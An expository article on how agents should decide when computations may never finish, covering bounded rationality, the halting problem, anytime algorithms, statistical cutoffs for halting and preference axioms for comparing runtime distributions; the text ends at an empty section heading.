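# Decision procedures for agents whose calculations may never finish

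## Why a decision may have to be made before the calculation is finished

A decision procedure is a program that takes a description of a choice and, if it finishes, returns an action. Some procedures run for longer than the choice stays open, and some never stop. The study of how to choose under such limits goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity real organisms have. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, when they began to design real-time programs for hospitals and robots.

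### What standard decision theory takes for granted

A decision theory is a general rule for what makes an action the right one. Most start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, write the expected utility of a choice *c* as

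$$EU(c) = \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid c)\, U(o)$$

where *O* is the set of possible outcomes, *P(o | c)* the probability of outcome *o* given the choice, and *U(o)* its utility. Take a gamble with even odds of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is just money, the gamble is worth −5 + 10 = 5. With a two-thirds chance of losing, the same stakes come to zero. Decision theories differ over how to read the probability in the formula: causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is a sign of. Nothing in this section turns on that difference.

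The expected utility formula picks out an act but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses this in reply to critics who object that nobody could work out the expected utility of every step on a walk to the shop. An agent can act from habit, provided the habit leads to the right act. Schut and Wooldridge make a similar distinction between decision theory, which is about what to decide, and bounded rationality, which is about how to decide. They add that nobody devised decision theory as a program to run.

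The assumption of logical omniscience hides the work of deciding. It holds that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The rules of probability require this, since anything that follows from certainties must also have probability 1. The textbook's example is an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The factors, 181 and 457, follow from arithmetic most people know, so under the rules people should be certain of the answer, although they aren't.

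A logically omniscient agent also has no reason to calculate, because it already knows what any calculation would show. One of the textbook's exercises concerns an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which turn is better and then take it. If computing lowers the agent's payoff at all, turning one of the two ways immediately is better than sitting down. On the standard theory, calculation therefore has no benefit, and the theory can't address how much of it to do.

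*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a clear example. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6. An agent that follows the standard theory must compute the digit and take the first option if the digit is 1. This would take about 10^81 years at 300 billion instructions a second, even if each position up to that digit needed only one instruction.

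It is sensible to treat the digit as a coin flip, value the first option at 0.5 and take the 0.6. But giving the digit probability one half violates the standard rules of probability, which require a probability of 0 or 1 because the definition of pi settles the digit. It also gives calculation a value, which it lacks under those rules. An agent that could learn the digit before choosing would get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.8, so knowing the digit is worth up to 0.2. A digit near the start of pi may well be worth computing for that gain, but the 10^100th is not.

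In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that a person betting money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit to comply with decision theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that included the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

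### Questions that no procedure settles

The distant digits of pi are out of reach only in practice, because a method for computing them exists, but some questions have no method for answering them. A program that starts from 7 and subtracts 2 until it reaches exactly 0 will never stop, because it goes from 1 to −1. Anyone who reads the program can see this, but someone who only runs it can't be certain, however long they wait, that it will never stop.

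An agent that has to bet on whether programs stop would like a general test, but Alan Turing proved in 1937 that there isn't one. The problem of deciding whether a program stops on a given input is called the halting problem. Suppose a test *T* gave the right answer for every program and every input. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *T* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if *T* answers "stops" and stopping if *T* answers "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, it stops exactly when *T* answers "runs forever", so *T* is wrong about *D*. People can still settle the question for many particular programs, such as one that counts down from 7, and a rule for giving up after a set time can still be useful.

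A search for a proof may also never finish. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of them either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier ones. Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that systems of arithmetic with any power have a mechanical test for whether a list is a proof, but usually have none for whether a statement is provable. An agent can still search by writing out every string of symbols in order of length, checking each one, and stopping at the first proof of the statement it wants. This search will reach a proof if one exists and will go on forever otherwise. While it is running, the agent can't distinguish a search that will never end from one that is about to succeed.

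Kurt Gödel showed that such failures are unavoidable. By his first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Gödel's method produces such a statement mechanically from a specification of the system. The second theorem gives a familiar example, which is that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013).

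An agent that will press a button only after using its own proof system to prove that system consistent will never press it if the system is consistent. Searching for a disproof as well doesn't help, because the agent won't find one as long as everything the system proves about numbers is true. The designer can give the agent a stronger system that proves the original one consistent, but the stronger system has unprovable statements of its own.

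Turing's result and Gödel's are closely related. If some system correctly proved or refuted every statement of the form "this program stops", then searching through its proofs would be a general test for whether a program stops, which Turing ruled out.

### Answers out of reach, and answers that come too late

An intractable problem can be solved by a known method, but the method takes more time or computing power than anyone has. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two logically omniscient players who cared only about winning would therefore agree on a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Real players have to play because nobody can carry out the calculation needed to determine which of the three is true.

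Ordinary problems quickly get this large. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts the numbers a robot would have to store to represent probabilities and utilities for 50 independent yes-or-no propositions, if it made no simplifying assumptions. It would need two numbers for each of 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, combinations. Structure in the problem can greatly reduce that total, but not always by enough. Eric Horvitz, then working on medical software at Stanford, made this point in 1987 about networks of symptoms and diseases. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, a reissue of the 1987 paper) observes that medical problems often need networks in which several paths connect the same two facts. Exact calculation on these networks is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method is fast on all of them.

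Even an easy calculation can finish too late. A person can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds, though any computer can do it at once. Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) describes a robot that watches objects come out from behind a partition on a conveyor belt. It must classify each object before the belt carries it off the end, since even a correct answer is useless after that. But the longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

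Schut and Wooldridge give the medical example of MYCIN, an early program that advised on infectious diseases. MYCIN could not reach a decision until a 48-hour laboratory test was complete, but doctors often had to treat patients at the first signs of bacterial growth. The delay came from a laboratory test rather than a computation, but the choice is the same: whether to act now on part of the evidence or later on all of it.

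*Making decisions in a real computer*, a post on an online forum, gives an example of how little time a machine may have to decide. A machine that executes 300 billion instructions a second and feeds a network line carrying 10 billion bits a second has 30 instructions in which to decide on each bit. Thirty instructions might be enough to check whether the next bit matches the file it is sending, but they are far too few to judge whether some other file has become more urgent.

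The post concludes that sending bits in batches gains little or nothing. A batch of 64 bits gives the machine 1,920 instructions per decision, but to maximize expected utility it has to rank all 2^64 possible batches, about 1.8 × 10^19. The conclusion holds only if every string of 64 bits counts as an option. A designer would let the machine choose among the files in the queue, and with four files it has 480 instructions for each. But then the designer has done most of the deciding by cutting down the list of options before the machine was switched on.

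In practice, a simple program copies bits, and a slower one models the world and interrupts the copying when another file matters more. Once a video call shares the line, engineers add software that ranks traffic by importance. This ranking takes more than 30 instructions per bit, which slows the line, so the software is worth using only if there will be a lot of competing traffic. The choice is now between programs instead of between bits, and the post suggests choosing among whole decision theories the same way, by expected utility.

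### Algorithms that can stop early

How much harm a deadline does depends on what the procedure has produced by then. Horvitz complained that research on algorithms had treated a result as either a solution or nothing. Many methods can return something useful before they finish. Dean and Boddy coined the name "anytime algorithm" for one that returns an answer whenever its user interrupts it, with answers that improve in a well-behaved way as it runs. They also wanted it to be possible to suspend and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead.

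Sorting a list is a simple example. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) compares several sorting methods by how useful their partial results are. Selection sort is more flexible than heapsort. It repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and places it next, so after ten passes the ten smallest items are in place.

Horvitz illustrates the use of such methods with a patient in intensive care. An automated system needs the probability that the patient has a certain condition before it commits to a costly treatment. It can estimate this by repeated random sampling, which becomes more precise with time. But the patient is gasping for breath, and delay makes the estimate less useful, so Horvitz multiplies its value by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the delay grows. The product peaks well before the estimate is perfect. If the patient suddenly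 gets worse, the factor falls faster, and a cruder method that improves quickly at first becomes the better choice, although sampling would give better results in the long run. Which method is better therefore depends on the deadline. Horvitz's curves are illustrations, not measurements, but the reversal does not depend on their exact shape.

A contract algorithm must be told its running time in advance and may return no answer if interrupted earlier. For example, a route planner given ten seconds might choose a map just coarse enough to finish in that time, and still have no route at the ninth second. This is a problem only when the deadline is unknown. In that case, the agent can run the algorithm repeatedly, with running times of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keep the last finished answer. The run of 2^k seconds ends at time 2^(k+1) − 1, and the next one ends at 2^(k+2) − 1, so even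 if the interruption comes just before the next run ends, the latest answer comes from a run more than a quarter as long as the total time spent.

A search for a proof is worth nothing until it finishes. Dean and Boddy describe a class of procedures that have no value up to some fixed time and their full value from then on, and they think such procedures are adequate where the time available hardly varies. Proof search is similar, except that nobody knows the fixed time in advance, and there may not be one. Some theorem provers also give no hint of their progress. Horvitz and Klein point out that with resolution, a standard method that derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, the consequences derived so far don't indicate how close the search is to finishing.

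### Four standards for a rational agent

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes four standards that a designer might aim for. One is perfect rationality, the standard in economics textbooks, which requires an agent to act at every instant so as to maximise expected utility, given the information it has. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which action to choose takes time.

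Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that was rational when it began to deliberate. Much of artificial intelligence had accepted this standard on the assumption that a program that is right in principle can be made faster later. Russell and Subramanian object with the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. If the clock allows three minutes a move, that program would take about 6 × 10^44 years to answer, and it would lose on time to a program that immediately plays random legal moves. An agent that waits for a proof that doesn't exist fails to meet even this standard, because it never returns a choice.

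Under metalevel rationality, an agent picks the best combination of computation and action, taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. This is roughly what the statistician I. J. Good meant in 1971 by maximising expected utility with deliberation included. But picking the best computation is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Horvitz also saw this regress and concluded that designers would have to limit the effort by rule of thumb. Simple versions, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, do work but are not guaranteed to be the best available.

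Bounded optimality moves the question from actions and computations to programs. Given a machine *M*, the set *L_M* of programs it can run, and an environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where *V* is the value of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in *E*. Some program always meets this standard, at least when the set of programs is finite, as it is for a machine with limited memory. The definition also handles procedures that never answer. In Russell and Subramanian's formal model an agent that is still thinking can output a null action at each moment, so a procedure that runs forever gets a definite score, namely the value of doing nothing.

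Horvitz had used the same term more narrowly in 1987, for a system that selects the best of the inference strategies it already has. Russell and Subramanian look for the best of all the programs the machine can run, and they accept that this program may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

Bounded optimality gives the designer a way to score programs but no method for writing them, so somebody still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as the illustration. That is far from a general method, and Oesterheld and colleagues say bluntly that there can be no theory of how best to use a given amount of computing on an arbitrary problem.

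The designer therefore has to work through narrower questions, roughly in this order. Will the procedure finish, and what would count as evidence that it won't? If it may not finish, is it worth running when a quick approximate procedure is available? When should the agent stop it and act on the results so far? If several procedures might help, how should the agent divide computing time among them? And if those procedures use different decision theories, which one should determine the action?

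## Estimating whether a calculation will ever finish

The simplest way to handle a calculation that may never finish is to set a cutoff time and abandon the calculation if it is still running then. Ideally, the cutoff would be late enough that any calculation still running would never finish. For proof searches, no formula that a computer can evaluate gives such a cutoff.

### Why no computable cutoff is safe

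Suppose a designer had a computable function *f* such that every provable statement of *n* symbols has a proof of at most *f(n)* symbols. An agent could then determine whether a given statement is provable by computing *f(n)* and searching all proofs up to that length. If it found no proof, the statement would not be provable.

The agent could use the same method to find out whether any given program stops. If a program stops, a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof that it stops, and any system with enough arithmetic can reproduce that proof. If the program runs forever, a system that proves only true statements can't prove that it stops. The statement "this program stops" is therefore provable exactly when it is true. A test for provability would then be a general halting test, which Turing proved impossible, so the formula *f* can't exist.

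For any computable formula *f* the designer picks, however fast it grows, infinitely many provable statements have no proof within the limit. If there were only finitely many such statements, the designer could add a constant to *f* large enough to cover them all, but no computable formula covers every provable statement.

There are finitely many programs of a given length, so one of those that stop takes the longest. Any program of that length that runs longer will never stop. Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, call the slowest program's running time the critical time. No program can compute the critical time for every length, so any cutoff that a computer can calculate will sometimes come too early. The useful question is how often this happens.

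### Programs that stop early and programs that never stop

Calude and Stay start with a toy machine that has eight three-bit programs. Six of them stop, at times 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16. Of the six programs still running at time 5, four will stop later. This fraction falls to three out of five after time 8, two out of four after time 14, one out of three after time 15, and zero after time 16. With such a table for a real machine, a designer could look up the chance that a running program will stop. But completing the table requires waiting for the slowest halting program, so the critical time is again the obstacle.

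To get round this, Calude and Stay postulate a computable probability distribution over running times, which lets them compute a time *T* after which a program that is still running has a probability below 2^−*k* of ever stopping. The bound is the total probability that the distribution assigns to times from *T* on, so its reliability depends on that postulate. In their own example, *T* has to exceed *k* plus a constant that depends on the machine. If that constant is 2, a program of any length that is still running after 13 steps has less than one chance in 1,000 of stopping, which can't be realistic for ordinary software.

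Calude and Stay's other argument needs no postulate. Suppose an *N*-bit program stops after exactly *t* steps. Then "run this program and count its steps" describes *t* in little more than *N* bits. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own binary digits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than numbers. So if *t* has far more than *N* binary digits, it must be one of the rare numbers that a short program can generate, such as 2^1000. Calude and Stay prove that once an *N*-bit program has run for 2^(2*N*+2*c*+1) steps, where *c* is a constant of the machine, it can stop only at one of these rare times, whose share of all times shrinks towards zero.

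In this sense, most programs stop quickly or never, but for a 100-bit program the threshold for "quickly" is at least 2^201 steps, or about 10^60. The formula requires more than 10^193 steps to bring the share of possible stopping times below 1%.

The share of times is also not a probability that the program will stop. A short program that counts to 2^1000 and then stops is certain to stop, even though numbers like 2^1000 are rare. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, turn the argument into an anytime algorithm. It computes a cutoff from the program and a chosen tolerance. If the program is still running after the cutoff, the algorithm reports that the program never stops, with a probability "according to density", though they acknowledge that density is not a probability in the standard sense. They also prove that the cutoff can't be lowered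 to one that grows in proportion to the program's number in a list of all programs. That number roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the cutoff grows exponentially with the length of the program.

### Setting the cutoff from a sample of running times

Calude and Monica Dumitrescu of Bucharest University then tried a statistical approach in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (2018). The paper assumes a computable distribution for the running times of halting programs only. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and the cutoff is the time by which a share 1 − ε of the halting programs have stopped. The algorithm runs any program up to the cutoff and, if the program is still running, declares that it will never stop.

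In their main example, Calude and Dumitrescu give program number *x* a weight of 2^−*x*/*t* if it stops after *t* steps, then scale the weights to add up to 1. Running time aside, each program has half the weight of the one before it, so the first few programs largely determine the cutoff. They concede that the cutoff could be large and suggest testing the assumed distribution against a sample of real running times.

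Two years later they dropped the assumed distribution, whose choice they now called "rather subjective and hard to substantiate", and used the sample itself. Calude and Dumitrescu (2020), in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose the error rate ε, a safety margin λ smaller than ε, and an acceptable risk δ that the sample is misleading. Draw a sample of *N* halting programs, where *N* is at least ln(1/δ)/(2λ²).
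2. Run every program in the sample until it stops, and record how long it took.
3. Sort the times from shortest to longest. The cutoff *T* is the time at position *N*(1 − ε + λ), rounded up.
4. Run the program in question up to time *T*. If it is still running, declare that it will never stop.

The designer does the first three steps once and can then test any number of programs. A sample may by chance contain too many fast programs, so the algorithm uses a margin λ to read the cutoff from a position slightly later than 1 − ε.

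One of the published cases has ε = 0.01, λ = 0.005 and *N* = 100,000. The risk is then

$$\delta = e^{-2N\lambda^2} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$$

and the position is 99,500. The cutoff fails to meet its target only if less than 99% of all halting programs stop by that time. In that case, at least 99,500 programs in the sample came from a group that would supply fewer than 99,000 on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than 0.0067. The true chance is far smaller, below 10^−60, because counts like this one typically vary by only about 31 from sample to sample. If the algorithm misleads anyone, bad luck in the draw is unlikely to be the reason.

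Position 99,500 is a place in a sorted list, not a running time, and the program there may have run for forty steps or forty billion. Calude and Dumitrescu blur the two in their closing remarks, where they call the formula for the position a "temporal bound" and describe the cutoff as reasonably small. Their tables list sample sizes and positions but no running times, so they don't show that the cutoff is small. In the closing summary, they also tell the user to run the program for as long as the slowest program in the sample, at position 100,000. That cutoff is at least as safe as the one at 99,500 but may be far later.

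### What the error rate measures

With ε = 0.01, the algorithm wrongly gives up on at most 1% of the programs that halt. An agent whose calculation is still running at the cutoff instead needs the probability that this calculation will halt. Calude and Dumitrescu define the error correctly in their formal treatment, but the introduction to their 2018 paper describes it as "the probability that the program may eventually stop", which makes the two easy to confuse.

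The share of halting programs that outlast the cutoff can differ greatly from the chance that a program still running at the cutoff will halt. Suppose that half of 100,000 programs halt, and that 1% of those outlast the cutoff. Then 500 halting programs are still running at the cutoff, along with the 50,000 that never halt, so a program still running has a chance of 500 in 50,500, or about 1%, of halting. If 99.9% of the programs halt instead, 999 of them outlast the cutoff and only 100 programs never halt, so the chance is 999 in 1,099, or about 91%. The algorithm classifies all 1,099 as never halting and is wrong about roughly 91% of them, even though it meets its guarantee of misclassifying no more than 1% of the halting programs.

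In general, if a share *h* of programs halt and a share ε of those outlast the cutoff,

$$P(\text{halts} \mid \text{still running}) = \frac{h\varepsilon}{h\varepsilon + (1 - h)}$$

With ε = 0.01, the chance reaches one half when *h* is about 99%. A designer who launches only calculations that look likely to succeed may well be in that range. In that case, a calculation that runs past the cutoff is often just hard, and whether to continue depends on what the agent would lose by waiting.

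### How many programs halt

The formula needs a value for *h*, but no such value exists for programs in general. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, show how much depends on the details of the machine. They consider Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of states. In their version, the tape has a left end, where the head starts.

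In a random program with many states, nearly every early step leads to a state that the program has not used before, and the instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore follows a random walk, which eventually reaches the end of the tape if the tape has one. As the number of states grows, the share of programs whose head falls off the tape before any state repeats approaches 100%. Running a program for as many steps as it has states is enough to tell whether it is one of these. This solves the halting problem for almost all programs on the machine, but only because almost all of them behave in this trivial way.

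If falling off the tape counts as halting, *h* approaches 1; otherwise it approaches 0. Under the formula above, the choice of convention therefore determines whether a running program is nearly certain to halt or nearly certain not to. The argument also fails on a tape that is infinite in both directions, where Hamkins and Miasnikov could quickly classify only about 13.5% of programs, the ones with no instruction that leads to the halting state.

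Real programming languages have similar quirks. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if files with syntax errors count as C++ programs, almost every C++ program does nothing. In *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) similarly prove that in BF, a language with eight one-character symbols, the share of strings that are valid programs falls towards zero as the strings get longer. If invalid strings count as never halting, an algorithm that always answers "never halts" is right almost every time. It loses this advantage when Köhler and colleagues number only the valid programs.

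*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) excludes such tricks by considering only optimal machines. On an optimal machine, the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. Even on these machines, the share of programs of up to *n* bits that halt does not approach a limit as *n* grows, so the share among short programs does not predict the share among longer ones. An agent's designer would do better to count how often the agent's own kind of calculation finishes.

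### Where the sample comes from

The 2020 algorithm also assumes that the program under test comes from the same distribution as the sample. But nobody can draw fairly from all halting programs, because that would require knowing which programs halt. Calude and Dumitrescu generate the sample by running many programs in parallel and collecting those that stop. In one version of their method, they stop collecting at a set time limit. All the running times in that sample are below the limit, and so is the cutoff, no matter how many other programs would halt later.

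On the toy machine, a designer who stops collecting after three programs have halted gets the times 1, 1 and 8. The cutoff is then at most 8, so it misses the programs that stop at 14, 15 and 16, which are half of all those that halt. A larger sample would avoid this if the designer picked the programs first and then waited for every halting one to finish. But that wait has no computable limit, so the designer must at some point give up on the programs still running, and the sample was meant to help decide when to do that.

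Even a perfect sample would not make a fixed cutoff reliable for every program. Any probability distribution over the halting programs puts at least 99% of its weight on some finite set of them. A cutoff set at the running time of the slowest program in that set will therefore have an error rate of at most 1% for that distribution. The cutoff may be useless for programs outside the set, and an agent that takes on larger and larger problems will eventually encounter them.

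The negative results concern this case, with all programs of a given size weighted equally as the size grows. Köhler and colleagues consider languages in which, for each computable function, the programs that compute it make up at least a fixed share of all programs at every large size. For any such language, there is an error rate above zero that every algorithm reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes. Yet for any error rate above zero, however small, some algorithm achieves it at infinitely many other sizes. So an algorithm can do very well at the sizes its designer tests and badly at others.

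On optimal machines, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the error rate of any single algorithm stays above some positive number at all large sizes. Their proof uses *H*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that halt, which has no description much shorter than *n* bits. Suppose an algorithm were wrong about only one program in 2^*d*. Counting the programs it classifies as halting would give *H* to within roughly 2^(*n*−*d*), and about *n* − *d* further bits would correct the count. This would describe *H* in about *n* − *d* bits plus a few to specify *d*, which is too short if *d* is large, so the algorithm can't be wrong that rarely. The result also holds for algorithms that toss coins.

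Bienvenu and colleagues also estimate how long a designer would have to wait for most of the halting programs to finish. They use the busy beaver function, BB(*n*), which is the longest running time of any halting program of up to *n* bits and grows faster than any computable function. If a machine runs every program of up to *n* bits for BB(*n*/2) steps, the number of halting programs still unfinished is 2^(*n*/2), to within a constant factor. For *n* = 100, running each program for BB(50) steps leaves about 10^15 halting programs unfinished, out of some 10^30 programs.

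### A long search that has found no proof

Zenil's *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) applies Calude and Stay's ideas to waiting times in automated theorem proving. In the formula above, *h* becomes the probability that the statement is provable, if the agent may assign such a probability, and ε becomes the probability that the search would not have found a proof by now if one exists. For a search through all possible proofs, ε is usually close to 1.

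Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 100 symbols and a computer checks a trillion strings a second, shortest first. After ten billion years it will have checked every string of up to 14 symbols and some of those with 15. Almost no interesting theorem has a proof that short in a basic formal system, so failing to find one is very weak evidence that no longer proof exists. If the search had a 99% chance of missing the proof of a provable statement, an agent that started at 50% should lower its probability that the statement is provable only to 49.7%.

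Practical theorem provers and human mathematicians search far more cleverly, but they can also go a long time without success. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and it remained unproved for 167 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. Anyone who had concluded from the long failure to find a proof that none existed would have been wrong.

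Calude and Stay had used the same hypothesis as an example of a halting problem. A program of 7,780 bits can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one, so the hypothesis is true exactly when the program runs forever. The 2026 proof establishes that the program runs forever, which running it could never have shown. Calude and Stay's threshold for a program of that length is more than 10^4,684 steps, and they considered such computations hopeless. They also pointed out that the threshold depends partly on the choice of machine. One can build a universal machine on which this program is a single bit long, which makes the threshold tiny for the same mathematical problem.

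A failed search is much better evidence that no proof exists when the same method usually succeeds on similar provable statements. If a prover finds proofs for 99% of the provable statements of some type within a minute, and half of the statements it receives are provable, then a statement still unproved after a minute has about a 1% chance of being provable. The designer can measure this success rate only on statements already known to be provable, and these are likely to be the easier ones.

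## Comparing a procedure that may never answer with a quick approximate one

Average running time cannot distinguish between procedures that may never finish, because any positive chance of running forever makes the average infinite. For example, a proof search that succeeds within a second 999,999 times in a million and otherwise runs forever has the same infinite expected running time as a search that never succeeds.

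*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) compares two algorithms on 100 problems. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in a second each, then spends ten days on the last one without solving it. Algorithm B spends ten days on each problem and solves none. Most people would choose A. But B may well have the lower average runtime, because it might have been minutes away from solving every problem, while A might need 100 years for its last one. If a bug keeps the long runs from ever ending, both averages are infinite.

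People can choose between the two procedures without knowing how long the unfinished runs would have taken, because they would stop a long run anyway and take a fallback action, which is what they do when no better answer is ready. For example, a delivery company has to send its drivers out at some point, even if its route-planning program is still running. It makes no difference to the company whether the program would have taken a thousand years to finish or a trillion.

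### Penalties for unfinished runs

A simple fix is to stop every run at a cutoff time of κ seconds, count each unfinished run as κ seconds, and average the running times. Graham and colleagues show what this assumes by putting a price on time. Suppose a user pays $1 per second of computing and earns *v* dollars for a solution. A run that solves the problem in *t* seconds makes a profit of *v* − *t* dollars, and an unfinished run loses κ dollars. Ranking algorithms by this profit is guaranteed to match ranking them by the capped average only if *v* is 0, so using the capped average amounts to treating a solution as worthless.

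Contest organisers usually add a penalty. Under penalised average runtime, or PAR, an unfinished run counts as *k* times the cutoff. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) gives the formula, here with κ for the cutoff and *t_c* for the running time on problem *c*:

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{solved}}} t_c + k\kappa\,|C_{\text{timeout}}|}{|C|}$$

If computing costs $1 a second, a penalty factor of *k* values a solution at (*k* − 1)κ dollars, where κ is the time limit in seconds. The 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* use PAR-2, which has a penalty factor of 2, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The entrants are SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. The rules thus make a solution worth 5,000 seconds of computing, whatever the solution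 is for. The PB26 competition, for a related class of problems, also moved its main ranking to PAR-2 in 2026 and kept the number of problems solved as a secondary ranking.

The penalty factor is arbitrary, and the score can improve just because the organisers allow more time. A solver that needs 110 seconds for a problem scores 200 under PAR-2 with a cutoff of 100 seconds, but 110 with a cutoff of 120.

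Entrants also adapt to the scoring rule. In one contest, a team called Drifters spent 100 seconds preparing each problem, which did not hurt its rank by problems solved but lowered its rank under PAR-2. According to the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), the team would not have done this if the contest had used PAR-2 scoring.

Varying the penalty for unsolved problems tests a ranking only when one method is faster and another solves more. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* compares three methods that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems within 300 seconds each, and finds the same order for penalty factors of 1, 2 and 10. The order could not have changed, because the methods that solved more problems already had lower average scores at a factor of 1, and a larger factor only adds to each score in proportion to the number of unsolved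 problems.

### Six conditions on preferences

Instead of picking a score and then looking at the rankings it produces, Graham and colleagues start from the user's preferences. They describe each algorithm by its runtime distribution, the probabilities of its possible running times, including the chance that it never stops. For now, all algorithms give equally good answers when they finish. A lottery between two algorithms means that a random draw decides which one to run. The preferences have to meet six conditions:

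1. Transitivity: a user who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
2. Monotonicity: if the user prefers A to B, a lottery between them is better the more likely it is to pick A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the user's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if the user replaces each possible running time with a lottery that is just as good, the algorithm as a whole stays just as good.
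5. Eagerness: an algorithm that always takes *t* seconds is at least as good as one that always takes *t* seconds or longer.
6. Relevance: solving the problem before the cutoff is strictly better than failing to solve it.

The user finds the utility *u*(*t*, κ) of a run that takes *t* seconds when κ seconds are available by comparing the run with a lottery that gives the answer immediately with probability *p* and otherwise never gives it. The utility is the value of *p* at which the two are equally good. It is 1 for an immediate answer, never rises as *t* grows, stays above 0 until *t* reaches κ, and is 0 from then on. A run that never ends therefore has a utility of 0 rather than minus infinity.

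Graham and colleagues prove that a user who meets the six conditions likes A at least as much as B exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim A,\ \kappa \sim K}[u(t,\kappa)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim B,\ \kappa \sim K}[u(t,\kappa)]$$

where *K* is the probability distribution of the cutoff time. Apart from a change of scale or zero point, *u* is the only function with this property. The proof replaces each running time with its equivalent lottery, which independence allows. An algorithm then reduces to a single lottery between an immediate answer and none, and its chance of the immediate answer is the average of *u*. By monotonicity, the user prefers the algorithm with the larger chance.

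Independence is the most disputed of the six. Experiments going back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 show that people often violate it, in many cases to avoid the worst possible outcome. Graham and colleagues reply that an algorithm differs from an investment because the user can stop it. If an algorithm takes either one second or 100 years, a user who sees it still running after about two seconds will stop it rather than wait 100 years.

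That reply covers lost time but not the harm of having no answer. A doctor who stops a slow diagnostic program still has a patient to treat, and if the fallback treatment is poor, the doctor has the same reason Allais's subjects had to avoid the worst outcome. But Graham and colleagues claim only that anyone who accepts their conditions, including independence, must rank algorithms by expected utility.

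### Where the utility function comes from

The theorem does not specify the shape of *u*, which depends on the user's circumstances. If the deadline is certain and any answer before it is equally good, *u* is 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards, and the best algorithm is the one most likely to finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, the utility of a run of *t* seconds is the probability that the deadline comes later than *t*. For a deadline equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and κ₀, *u*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/κ₀, which falls linearly to zero at κ₀.

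When the user doesn't know the deadline's full distribution, Graham and colleagues suggest the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to the known facts. If the user knows only that the deadline averages κ₀, this gives *u*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/κ₀). If the user knows only its rough order of magnitude, it gives a Pareto function, which in its simplest form is 1 up to κ₀ and κ₀/*t* after that, so doubling a running time beyond κ₀ halves the utility. With κ₀ at one second, algorithm A from the opening example scores at least 0.99 and algorithm B at most 1/864,000, so A is now clearly better, however long the unfinished runs would have taken.

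### Estimating utility from unfinished runs

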